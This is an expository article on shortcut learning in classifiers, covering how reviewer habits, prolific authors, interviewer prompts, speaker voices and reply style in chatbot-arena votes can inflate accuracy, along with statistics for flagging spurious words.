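The variation in accuracy between Yelp reviewers is also closer to what chance would produce than it is on Amazon. If the model were equally accurate on every Yelp reviewer, the 10th percentile would be 60.1 percent, about four points above the actual figure. On Amazon, the gap is more than eleven points.

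The lowest accuracy on a new Amazon reviewer was 12.0 percent, or 9 correct predictions out of 75. Picking one of the five ratings at random would get 15 right on average. This suggests that the model makes a consistent error for that reviewer, perhaps usually predicting one star too many. A misleading writing style could cause this, but so could a reviewer who rates more harshly than others.

### Reviewers who use the star scale differently

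Suppose two people write "Does what it should", but one gives five stars and the other four. A model that sees only the text can't be right about both, even if it uses no shortcuts. *Seeing stars*, an early paper on predicting ratings from text, lists this as a potential obstacle, because an understated author's high praise may seem lukewarm to others.

The problem arises when A gives more stars than B for the same words, because the text can't account for that difference. A might also be positive more often because A buys better products, but then A's text would usually be more positive too. Both differences can contribute to the between-group association, because both change a reviewer's average rating.

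Even people find it hard to recover small differences in rating. In *Seeing stars*, two people compared film reviews and were always right when the ratings were at least one and a half stars apart, but only 83 percent of the time when the difference was one star and 69 percent when it was half a star. The one-star figure rests on only 41 comparisons, and one of the two people was much more accurate than the other. Still, the figure suggests that a model is unlikely to always distinguish four stars from five.

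Gao, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling User Leniency and Product Popularity for Sentiment Classification*, tried to use rating habits directly. They measure *user leniency* by the shares of positive and negative reviews among a user's other reviews, and *product popularity* by the same shares among other people's reviews of the product. Their classifier predicts only whether a review is positive or negative, and it doesn't need any training reviews from the users it will meet later. It works in two steps:

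1. It labels every test review from the words alone.
2. It computes leniency and popularity from those provisional labels, then labels every review again using the words and these shares.

On 188,350 Amazon reviews, accuracy rose from 90.11 to 91.01 percent. The gain is small, but the users in this dataset wrote only 1.5 reviews each on average, so there was usually little data for estimating leniency. Accuracy also improved when the classifier processed more test reviews at once, which gave it more reviews per user and product. But since Gao and colleagues added leniency and popularity together, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from leniency. Popularity may well matter more. On 50,000 film reviews for which they could identify the film but not the user, popularity alone raised accuracy from 91.35 to 92.68 percent.

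The two-step method could also make a shortcut worse. If the first step relied entirely on exclamation marks, it would label 90 of F's 100 reviews positive, although only 10 are. The second step would then treat F as very lenient, making it more likely to repeat the same mistakes.

Models could also be doing badly on strict reviewers because low ratings are rare in the training data. Koh and colleagues tested something close to this by weighting the training reviews so that all five ratings had equal influence. Accuracy at the 10th percentile fell from 53.8 to 52.0 percent, so the imbalance between ratings doesn't seem to be the main problem. The experiment doesn't show whether different people give different ratings for the same words.

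A developer with some rated reviews from each person could check whether the model's errors go in one direction. If predictions for F are nearly always too high, F could be a strict rater, or the exclamation marks in F's reviews could be raising the predictions. Deleting the exclamation marks would help show which explanation is right. F's predicted ratings should fall if the model relied on the marks, and stay about the same if F is just strict.

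Comparing the ratings that different people give with identical text would test their rating habits without a model. If "Works great" regularly gets four stars from one person and five from another, the words can't explain the difference, and the test is stronger if both people are reviewing the same product. Amazon-WILDS is unsuitable for this because Koh and colleagues excluded generic reviews by removing any whose text matched another person's review. The larger Amazon collection they drew from should still contain these duplicates.

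### When the reviewer's identity is legitimate information

Some researchers think a model should account for differences between reviewers, so they give it the reviewer's identity as an input. *Improving Review Representations with User Attention and Product Attention for Sentiment Classification* (2018) starts from the idea that the same word can express different emotional intensity for different users. Earlier work by Tang, Qin and Liu combined user and product information in a single representation of the review. The 2018 paper argues that this is a mistake because some words reflect the user's preferences and others reflect the product. Its model therefore builds two representations of the review, one focused on words relevant to the user and the other on words relevant to the product, and uses both to predict the rating.

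More recent models also use the text of past reviews. In *Improving Document-Level Sentiment Analysis with User and Product Context*, Lyu, Foster and Graham (2020) gave a model the reviewer's past reviews and other people's reviews of the same product. This improved on the best earlier results on IMDB and Yelp data, with a largest gain of more than two percentage points. *Exploiting Rich Textual User-Product Context for Improving Sentiment Analysis* (2022) reports further gains with several language models, including for users and products with few reviews.

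These results show that knowing the reviewer can help predict the rating, but they don't show that leniency is the reason. As in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, a reviewer's past reviews also reveal what they like and what they complain about.

Whether a model should use the writer's identity depends on what the label means. If a website wants to predict how many stars reviewer A will give a product, A's leniency helps determine the answer, so it isn't a spurious feature. If a manufacturer wants to know how well customers like a product, leniency is spurious, because two equally satisfied customers should count equally. A moderator deciding whether a comment is abusive would usually want the same words to get the same label regardless of who wrote them.

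Even when leniency is legitimate information, exclamation marks are a poor way to estimate it, and a person's past ratings are much better. *Seeing stars* suggests that a site that publishes selected critics could ask new ones for sample reviews with ratings. Ten such reviews from F would probably show that F is hard to please, however many exclamation marks they contained. A system that relies on past ratings still needs a sensible way to treat people who have never rated anything.

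### Products and categories as overlapping groups

Every review also belongs to a product and a product category, and either can be the group $G$ in the covariance formula. Words such as "chapter" or "battery" indicate what kind of product someone bought. If average ratings differ between kinds of product, these words can become shortcuts, just as a reviewer's style can.

Reviewer and product category can also be confounded. If A reviewed only novels and B reviewed only phone cables, we couldn't tell from their 200 reviews whether A likes exclamation marks or people generally use more of them when writing about novels. Comparing reviewers within a single category would help, but it can leave few reviews to compare. Someone whose 75 reviews are spread evenly over 15 categories has only five in each.

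Categories do have one advantage over reviewers for research, which is that they contain far more text. To find out how hard a group is, one can train a model on that group alone and use its accuracy as a reference. Koh and colleagues note that individual reviewers wrote too little for this, but they could do it for categories. They trained a model on books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics, and compared it on other categories with models trained on those categories:

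| Test category | Trained on the four other categories | Trained on the test category |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, shoes and jewellery | 75.2 | 83.0 |
| Pet supplies | 76.8 | 78.8 |

The model scored 75.4 percent on the four categories it was trained on and 75.2 percent on clothing. Although these scores are nearly equal, something had gone wrong, because the model trained on clothing did almost eight points better on that category. Accuracy on beauty products was 83.1 percent even though the model wasn't trained on them, so some categories are easier than others. Likewise, low accuracy on one reviewer doesn't establish that a model uses a shortcut, and normal accuracy doesn't rule it out.

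The gap was small or absent in most of the other categories. Koh and colleagues warn that some of the reference models had much less training data, which could hide a real loss.

They also compared the model trained on four categories with one trained on the same number of book reviews alone. The model trained on four categories did better in most unseen categories, scoring 79.7 instead of 75.5 percent on patio, lawn and garden products, for example. This is what one would expect if variety weakens links that are peculiar to one group, because a habit of people who review novels is less useful for predicting ratings when the training data also includes reviews of products such as kettles.

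### When a few authors write most of one class

Identity becomes a much stronger clue when a few people write most of the texts with a particular label. The best-known case is Waseem and Hovy's (2016) collection of 16,165 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither, which many researchers have used to build detectors of abusive language. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that two users wrote more than 70 percent of the sexist tweets and one user wrote 99 percent of the racist ones. A classifier could find nearly all the racist tweets by learning this user's style or favourite topics.

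Wiegand and colleagues became suspicious because a score seemed too high. They used *F1*, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that are abusive) with recall (the share of abusive tweets that the classifier flags). Abuse is harder to detect when it contains no abusive words, and only 44 percent of the abusive tweets in this collection contain a word from their list of abusive words. Yet a simple classifier scored 80.5 percent, compared with 71.8 percent on another collection where the share was 51 percent.

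Topic also contributes to the problem. Waseem and Hovy's collection included many tweets about women as football commentators, and words like "football" and "sport" occurred in it almost only in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues applied a classifier trained on this collection to 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labeled 70 percent of them abusive, although at most about 5 percent were. Wiegand and colleagues attribute this error to how Waseem and Hovy searched for tweets, but a few prolific authors who often write about the same subject could have a similar effect.

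Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined the 14,949 tweets from the collection that were still online in late 2018. Of the 1,590 users who wrote them, 491 wrote all the sexist tweets and only eight wrote all the racist ones. Two users wrote 65 percent of the racist and sexist tweets combined, which Arango and colleagues call hateful.

The racist label never varies among the tweets of the other 1,582 users, so its covariance with any feature is zero for these users in the covariance formula. All of the within-group association therefore comes from the remaining eight users. As a result, a correlation between a word and racism in this dataset mostly reflects who uses the word, rather than how people's language changes when they write something racist.

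Arango and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary classifier that recognises only the most prolific sexist author and the most prolific racist author. It labels every tweet by the first as sexist, every tweet by the second as racist, and all other tweets as harmless. They calculate that its F1 would be 87 percent, even though it would be useless on tweets by anyone else.

### Splitting the data by text or by author

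Researchers often split a dataset at random into training and test texts. If they split it tweet by tweet, a prolific author's tweets will end up in both sets, and recognising the author will help on the test just as it did in training. In the example of A and B, a model that recognises the two reviewers and ignores everything else would score 75 percent on a random split by review. On new reviewers, its score would depend on whether people who write like A also rate like A.

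To measure the effect, Arango and colleagues reran two published detectors, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and one by Agrawal and Awekar. The original papers reported F1 scores of 93 and 94 percent. These high scores had other causes besides author overlap. Badjatiya and colleagues had used the test tweets when building their numerical representations of words. Agrawal and Awekar had duplicated hateful tweets before splitting the data, so the same tweet could appear in both the training and test sets.

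Arango and colleagues first corrected these mistakes while still splitting by tweet. They then split the data so that no author appeared on both sides of the split. *Macro F1* in the table is the F1 score averaged over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Detector | Macro F1, split by tweet | Macro F1, split by author | Hateful tweets found, split by author |
|---|---|---|---|
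| Badjatiya and colleagues | 73.1 | 43.9 | 15.4% |
| Agrawal and Awekar | 79.6 | 34.9 | 3.5% |

The two macro F1 columns aren't exactly comparable. The split by tweet used three labels, while the split by author combined racist and sexist tweets into one hateful label. Fewer labels usually make a task easier, so this difference is unlikely to explain the fall. The precision and recall figures also imply that slightly more than half of the test tweets in the split by author were hateful, compared with about a third of the whole dataset.

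Recall also fell, and it doesn't depend on how common hateful tweets are. When Arango and colleagues split the data by tweet, the detector by Badjatiya and colleagues found 64 percent of the racist tweets and 48 percent of the sexist ones. Agrawal and Awekar's detector found 81 and 77 percent. On tweets by new authors, it missed more than 96 percent of the hateful ones.

Only part of this drop is inflation, however. A model that has seen abuse from just a few people can't learn much about how others write it, so a detector trained on this dataset would do badly on new authors even if it never used identity as a shortcut. The split by author measures how well the detector works on new authors, but it can't separate the effect of a shortcut from that of a lack of variety in the training data.

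The fall is also far larger than the 2.8-point fall on Amazon. No reviewer there has nearly as much influence, since the training set contains 1,252 people with an average of about 196 reviews each. Counting the authors who wrote the reviews in each class is therefore a quick way to judge how misleading a random split might be.

One remedy is to limit the number of texts per author, as Wiegand and colleagues also suggest. Arango and colleagues allowed at most 250 tweets per user in each class and added 1,430 hateful tweets from another dataset. Macro F1 on authors not seen in training rose to 78.4 percent for Badjatiya and colleagues' detector and 75.8 percent for Agrawal and Awekar's.

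This change may have introduced a new shortcut. All the added tweets were hateful, while every harmless tweet still came from the original collection, so anything typical of the second dataset now predicts hate. Results on a third dataset, from the 2019 SemEval competition, suggest that this may have happened. The share of hateful tweets the detectors caught there rose from about 13 percent for both to 64 percent for one and 87 percent for the other, but the share of harmless tweets they correctly left unflagged fell from over 90 percent to 42 and 33 percent.

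Splitting by author or limiting texts per author requires a record of who wrote each text, which many public datasets leave out. When Arango and colleagues asked the SemEval organisers for this information, they refused, citing users' privacy and arguing that hate speech detection should be about language, not users. Arango and colleagues reply that researchers at least need to know whether many of the messages come from the same people. Withholding identifiers doesn't stop a classifier from learning an author's style, and it makes the problem harder for others to notice.

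## Speakers, interviewers and raters as shortcuts in dialogue data

A dialogue has at least two speakers, whereas a review usually has one author. The speakers respond to each other, so one speaker's turns can reveal information about the other. Dialogue labels also vary more. A label may describe a speaker (whether a patient is depressed), a single turn (whether it sounds angry) or a whole conversation (whether it ends in insults). In chatbot comparisons, the label records which of two replies a person preferred.

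The same turn can belong to several natural groups at once, and each grouping can leak something different:

| Grouping | What it can reveal about the label |
|---|---|
| Speaker | The label itself, if everything a person says has the same label |
| Interviewer | How the interviewer reacted to earlier answers |
| Conversation | The topic, the recording conditions and the other speaker's turns |
| Rater | One person's taste for long or heavily formatted replies |

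Testing on new speakers stops a model from benefiting from recognising people in the training data, but it doesn't deal with the other groupings. In the best-studied example, an interviewer asks everyone questions from the same list.

### Detecting depression from the interviewer's questions

DAIC-WOZ is a set of clinical interviews with 189 people, conducted by an animated character called Ellie, who is controlled by a person in another room. Ellie has a fixed repertoire of 191 prompts, including questions, expressions of sympathy and noises such as "uh huh". Participants also fill in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, and those who score 10 or more are counted as depressed. The fixed repertoire is meant to keep the interviews consistent, so one might expect Ellie's prompts to reveal little about the participant.

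Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested this by training models on only one side of the interviews. They used 107 interviews for training and 35 for evaluation, 12 of them with depressed participants. One of their models was a Longformer, a relative of BERT that can read long texts. The other was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which treats words and interviews as points in a network and estimates how strongly each word indicates depression. The scores are macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 1:

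| Model | Participant's answers only | Ellie's prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| GCN | 0.85 | 0.88 |

These differences come from only a few of the 35 interviews. Judging by the scores, the Longformer made nine mistakes with the answers and five with the prompts, while the GCN made five and four. This isn't strong evidence that the prompts are more informative than the answers. More importantly, models that saw only the interviewer's prompts were right about at least 30 of the 35 people. When Burdisso and colleagues labelled someone depressed only if both GCNs did, the score rose to 0.90, the highest reported at the time for a text-only system.

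Burdisso and colleagues then looked at where in each interview the GCN found words that indicated depression. These words were scattered throughout the participants' answers, but in Ellie's prompts they were concentrated in a narrow stretch after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental health problems. A second experiment supports this finding: a Longformer trained on the second half of Ellie's prompts scored 0.84, the same as with the full interview, while one trained on the first half scored only 0.60. The scores for the participants' answers were much closer, at 0.67 for the first half and 0.73 for the second.

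### Why a standard question can carry the label

In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues examine, the GCN relied on four of Ellie's questions and ignored "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" Ellie can ask anyone that question, so its presence doesn't indicate depression, but she asks "How long ago were you diagnosed?" only if the participant has said yes.

Suppose Ellie asks 100 people whether they have ever had a diagnosis, and 30 of them are depressed. In this invented example, 24 of the depressed people and 14 of the others say yes, and Ellie asks only those 38 a follow-up question. The first question occurs in every interview, so it doesn't help a model tell who is depressed. But 63 percent of the people who hear the follow-up are depressed, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. A model given only Ellie's prompts can work out a participant's answer from what she says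 next.

The follow-up does provide some information, since a past diagnosis is relevant to whether someone is depressed now. But the follow-up's link with the label depends on how Ellie interviews. If another interviewer asked everyone about therapy, the link would weaken or disappear. The model could also miss depressed people who had never seen a doctor about it, and they may be the people screening would help most.

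The natural groups are of little help in finding this shortcut. Ellie conducted every interview, so she can't be compared with another interviewer. Each participant has only one interview and one label, so there is also no association to examine within a participant.

Deleting Ellie's prompts doesn't remove all the information in them, because the participants' answers depend on what she asked. A participant who says "oh a long time ago" and then mentions a psychiatrist has revealed much of the question. Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, withheld Ellie's words from their model because of the evidence of a shortcut, but gave it 24 measurements of timing. Several of these describe Ellie's turns, such as how long they last. If her follow-up questions tend to be longer or shorter than her other prompts, the model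 could still use part of the shortcut through these measurements.

### Interviewer effects in other datasets

An overlapping team, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison on two more datasets. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ with interviews in which Ellie is fully automatic. ANDROIDS contains interviews in Italian with 116 people, of whom clinicians had diagnosed 64 with depression. The table gives macro F1 on the development data:

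| Dataset | Longformer, answers | Longformer, prompts | GCN, answers | GCN, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The model with only the interviewer's prompts did better in five of the six comparisons. But these scores are probably too high, because Watawana and colleagues also used the development data to choose the best version of each model.

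They therefore tested the chosen models on separate interviews from DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC. On DAIC-WOZ, the Longformer's result reversed, with scores of 0.68 for the answers and 0.53 for the prompts. The GCN still did slightly better with the prompts, at 0.62 against 0.59. A model that labelled everyone healthy would score about 0.41. The prompts seem to carry information about new participants, but far less than the development scores suggested. On E-DAIC, the Longformer still did better with the prompts, at 0.56 against 0.40 with the answers.

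ANDROIDS has the highest scores, even though its interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The GCN focused on questions about family, work and the past week. The interviewers may have asked patients these questions differently, but the way the transcripts were made could also explain the scores. For both ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, Watawana and colleagues treated all audio outside the participant's turns as the interviewer's and transcribed it with speech recognition. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the interviewer's lines include "Thanks for watching!", which is presumably a transcription error. If background noise or long pauses differ between depressed and healthy participants, such errors could also help a model predict the label.

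### Recognising the speaker

With audio, a model can also recognise a participant's voice. Every clip of a DAIC-WOZ participant has the same label, so a model trained on some of a participant's clips can label the others by recognising the voice.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much this matters. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They divided the participants into 151 people for training and 38 for testing.
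2. They split each test participant's clips into two halves and kept one half, 714 clips in total, as the test set.
3. They trained one version of each model on 5,117 clips from the 151 training participants.
4. They trained another version on the same number of clips, but replaced 714 of them with the unused clips from the 38 test participants.

This comparison is cleaner than Arango and colleagues' comparison of splits by tweet and by author, because both versions use the same test and the same amount of training data. The table shows accuracy in percent for three models built on pretrained speech encoders. The last column shows how often the speaker could be identified from the model's internal representation; guessing would be right 2.6 percent of the time.

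| Model | Speakers heard in training | New speakers | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec | 97.7 | 58.7 | 91.0 |
| Wav2Vec, combining all layers | 98.3 | 70.3 | 95.0 |
| XLS-R with hand-designed sound features | 67.0 | 58.7 | 4.6 |

The two models that were nearly perfect on familiar speakers are also the ones whose representations identify the speaker. They do poorly on new speakers. Since 133 of the 189 participants are not depressed, always answering "not depressed" would be right about 70 percent of the time if the test clips have a similar mix.

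Yeh and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which penalises a model when its internal representation makes the speaker easy to identify. For the first Wav2Vec model, speaker identification fell to 67.3 percent, but accuracy on familiar speakers was still 94.8 percent. Accuracy on new speakers rose by less than four points, to 62.4 percent. For the model that combines all layers, accuracy on new speakers fell by almost four points. Making speakers somewhat harder to identify therefore did not remove the shortcut.

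The recordings may also contain clues other than the voice. Each participant gave only one interview, so the familiar clips share a microphone, a room and a conversation with the test clips. Separating the person from the recording would require a second interview on another day. The effect may also be smaller in text, since a voice is probably easier to recognise than a writing style.

Speaker identity works differently in emotion recognition, where each turn has its own label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that in datasets such as RAVDESS, where the same actors record every emotion, a model can memorise an actor's voice instead of learning the emotion. But if every actor records each emotion equally often, the speaker's identity alone doesn't reveal the emotion. A model has to learn something more specific, such as how a particular actor sounds when angry. This can still inflate scores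 when the same actors appear in both the training and test data, but checking whether identity predicts the label would not detect it.

IEMOCAP, a widely used emotion dataset, contains dialogues between five pairs of speakers. Clips of one speaker often include some of the partner's speech, so both partners have to go on the same side of the train-test split. According to *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), however, half of previous studies divided the recordings at random.

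Even without such leaks, a model's performance can vary widely between people. In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025), recall averaged over the emotions was above 0.75 for fewer than 10 percent of speakers. As with the Amazon reviewers, this variation doesn't show whether a shortcut is responsible.

### Style in votes between chatbots

In a chatbot arena, a user types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous chatbots and votes for one. Both replies answer the same prompt from the same user, so neither the topic nor the user alone can explain which reply wins. But the replies nearly always differ in length or formatting, and people may vote for the one that looks better.

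Arenas usually turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength $\beta$. *Style control* adds terms for the differences in style between the two replies:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the replies in feature $f$, such as the amount of bold text, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The regression can estimate $\gamma_f$ separately from a chatbot's strength because the same chatbot uses more bold text in some replies than in others. Ranking the chatbots by $\beta$ then estimates which would win if their replies had the same measured style.

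*RSI Arena* (2026) notes that Arena, a popular site of this kind, has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025. Its version controls for reply length and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages.

The largest recent analysis uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined about 127,000 votes on 116 chatbots. Besides formatting and length, they measured readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary, the last by counting how many different words occur in each stretch of 50. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when a feature is one standard deviation higher in one reply than in the other:

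| Feature | Ignoring which chatbot wrote the reply | Accounting for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +32.3% | +16.8% |
| Average sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |

Much of the raw link between style and winning thus comes from differences between chatbots, just as differences between reviewers can link exclamation marks to high ratings. The most extreme example is sentence length. Chatbots that write longer sentences win more often, but the link nearly disappears after controlling for which chatbot wrote the response.

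The associations that remain are modest for a single vote. If two chatbots are equally strong, an 11 percent increase in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52.6 percent. Over many votes, these associations can still affect the ranking a lot. With all the style terms included, 36 of the 116 chatbots moved by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, while gpt-oss-120b, whose responses are heavily formatted, fell 48.

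The regression can't fully separate content from style, so the adjusted ranking isn't purely a ranking by content. Suppose a reply wins because it includes a step that the other leaves out. It will also be longer, and the regression may count the win as an effect of length. Zilinskas and colleagues make this point and compare their rankings with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. For 38 chatbots that also have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, the rank correlation with that score was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after controlling for formatting and 0.64 after controlling for everything. The difference between the first two figures could easily be chance, but there is no sign that adjustment brings the ranking closer to ability. Settling how much style itself matters would take an experiment that changes the presentation of a reply while keeping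 its content the same.

The effect of a feature also varies with conversation length. In Compar:IA conversations with only one prompt, bold text raises a reply's odds of winning by 15.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent in longer conversations. The effect of vocabulary variety falls much less, from 16.2 to 13.7 percent. Users decide whether to continue, so the drop for bold text doesn't show that reading more replies makes people care less about it.

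Length is even harder to summarise in one number. It raises the odds by 44.6 percent when replies are short but by only 6.3 percent when they are long. *Cheems* (2025), which studied ratings of Chinese replies, found that people tended to favour the longer reply when the difference in length was moderate but the shorter one when it was very large, a reversal that a single coefficient for length can't represent.

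### Raters who reward style differently

Each rater's votes also form a natural group, and raters' tastes can differ. If a few people who prefer long replies cast most of the votes, a model trained on those votes will favour long replies too. Researchers can't always check for this, because some datasets, including the Compar:IA release, don't identify users.

PRISM, a dataset from 2023, records who gave each rating. Each participant held several conversations. In each one, up to four chatbots answered the first prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. Their regression gives each conversation its own baseline, so it compares only answers that the same person rated for the same prompt. This rules out the possibility that longer answers get higher ratings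 merely because generous raters ask questions that need long answers.

Length still had the strongest association with score of the twelve measured features. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for greater relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for more lists and headings. Answers with refusals or disclaimers lost about two points. Participants also tended to describe longer answers as more factual, so the association with length may partly reflect a preference for answers that contained more factual content, or seemed to.

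Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people in how much they reward length. For example, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate one person's taste well. Adding personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of raters in general improved them by 1.11 points.

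The shortage of data per person also makes other evidence of disagreement hard to interpret. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked chatbots separately for 115 users of Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and compared each ranking with the overall one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average correlation was just 0.04, which they interpret as strong evidence that the overall ranking fails most users. But some of these users had cast only 25 votes. With 20 chatbots in the data, that is an average of two or three appearances per chatbot, so even a user who agreed perfectly with the majority could end up with a very different ranking. Elo ratings, which change only gradually after each vote, gave an average correlation of 0.43 for the same users. This large difference between methods suggests that much of the disagreement is noise.

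### Matching conversations on topic

Arena votes and PRISM ratings compare several chatbots' answers to the same prompt. Researchers who study ordinary conversations have to find comparable conversations themselves. Suppose the task is to predict from the first two comments whether a discussion will end in a personal attack. Discussions of politics may end in attacks more often than discussions of geology, so a model could do well by recognising the topic. *Conversation Modeling to Predict Derailment* (2023) gives this as the reason for pairing each conversation that turns hostile with a civil one on a similar topic.

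Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, introduced this design for Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to an article. They used a toxicity classifier to find candidates, then asked crowdworkers to confirm that each conversation started civilly and to judge whether it ended in a personal attack. They paired each conversation that ended in an attack with a civil one from the same talk page, choosing the closest in time when there were several. This produced 1,270 conversations, or 635 pairs, from 582 pages. Each page has the same number of hostile and civil conversations, so knowing the page doesn't help predict the label. Zhang and colleagues also tested each model on pages absent from its training data.

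The model had to predict which conversation in a pair would end in an attack. Word counts did no better than chance, and the participants' number of edits and whether they were anonymous gave 51.2 percent accuracy. Individual words gave 56.7 percent, and politeness cues, such as greetings, hedges and direct questions, gave 60.5 percent. People who read the same comments were right 72 percent of the time. Topic can't easily explain the politeness result, although two discussions on one talk page can still concern different disputes.

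Later datasets use the same idea with different safeguards. *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment* (2021) describes a larger Wikipedia set of 4,188 conversations and a second set from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. The Reddit set also controls for topic, but its creators didn't check that the earlier comments were civil. A model could therefore do well on it by detecting rudeness in those comments.

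Matching on topic also leaves differences between speakers in place. Some editors may habitually open with blunt questions and also be quick to attack people. Bluntness would then partly identify the editor. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this. When someone other than the eventual attacker started a conversation, the opening comment looked more like those in civil conversations, and the warning signs became clearer once the attacker replied. Comparing hostile and civil conversations by the same editor would hold such habits constant but would exclude editors who appear in only one kind of conversation.

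## Listing candidate features and deciding which are spurious

Comparing conversations on one page, or by one editor, holds many features constant, but it doesn't show which feature was predicting the label. To find out, an analyst needs a list of candidate features. Counting words can produce a long list in minutes, but deciding which candidates are spurious takes longer, partly because researchers disagree about what "spurious" means.

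### Counting words and labels

The simplest approach is to count how often each word occurs with each label. In an invented collection of 5,000 reviews, half of them positive, the counts might look like this:

| Feature | Reviews containing it | Positive | Share positive | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heirloom" | 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| "excellent" | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0.85 | 8.0 |
| "!!" | 400 | 260 | 65% | 0.38 | 6.0 |
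| "and" | 2,500 | 1,350 | 54% | 0.11 | 4.0 |

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares the share of positive reviews among those with the feature to the share among all reviews, which is 50 percent here. It is the logarithm of the first share divided by the second (base 2 in the table). PMI ranks "heirloom" first, although the word appears in only three reviews, which is very weak evidence. Analysts who rank words by PMI therefore have to set a minimum number of occurrences.

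Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a statistic that takes the number of occurrences into account:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $p_0$ is the share expected if the feature and the label were unrelated, and $n$ is the number of occurrences. For "!!", the result is $0.15/0.025 = 6$. The formula relies on an approximation that only works for large $n$, so the value for "heirloom" is unreliable.

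Testing many words also produces many false alarms. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind as MultiNLI. If they had accepted a 1 percent risk of a false alarm for each word, about 280 words could have been flagged by chance. Instead, they divided the 1 percent by the number of words, which raises the required z to about 5. By that standard, "excellent" and "!!" would be flagged, but "and" would not.

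But "and" would pass in a larger collection. If it occurred in 4,000 reviews and 54 percent of them were still positive, its z would be 5.1. Gardner and colleagues make this point with a simple model of how people collect data. Suppose a word has no link to the label, but whoever assembles the dataset throws out a fraction $r$ of the negative examples that contain it and draws new examples instead. The share of positive examples among those with the word then becomes

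$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

however much data they collect. With $r = 0.2$ the share is 55.6 percent, and the word needs about 2,000 occurrences to pass the test. Big datasets therefore yield long lists of candidates, many of them very ordinary words. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to".

Even these words seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model one-word inputs, and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher on the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the model may treat the words differently in a full sentence.

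When using this test on text that comes in natural groups, an analyst should keep punctuation, which Gardner and colleagues removed before counting, so that the test can find features such as exclamation marks. The analyst should also list the number of reviewers next to each word's count, because the formula treats every occurrence as independent. If "scrumptious" occurs in 64 reviews and all are positive, its z is 8, even if one person wrote all 64.

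Adding more people helps with some candidate features but not others. Gardner and colleagues argue that as more people write examples for a dataset, their individual habits tend to cancel out, while shared habits remain. Similarly, adding reviewers would dilute the cook's favourite word, but it would not weaken the link between exclamation marks and high ratings if most people use more exclamation marks when they are pleased.

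### Hiding part of the text

Another way to find candidates is to train a model on only part of each text. If the model still predicts the label, that part must contain something that correlates with the label. Burdisso and colleagues, for example, trained a model on the interviewer's prompts alone.

In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) tested whether *stop words*, very common words such as "and", "of" and "the", could predict a text's label on their own. They deleted all other words, shuffled the stop words, and trained BERT to predict the label from the result. They also tried a simple score that adds up how much more common each stop word is in positive than in negative training texts. Both labels were equally common, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

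| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, shuffled stop words | Simple score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 97.6 | 77.3 | 70.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 94.2 | 68.7 | 64.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 85.2 | 60.5 | 60.4 |
| SST film reviews | 92.4 | 60.3 | 62.4 |
| Tweets (positive or negative emotion) | 98.4 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
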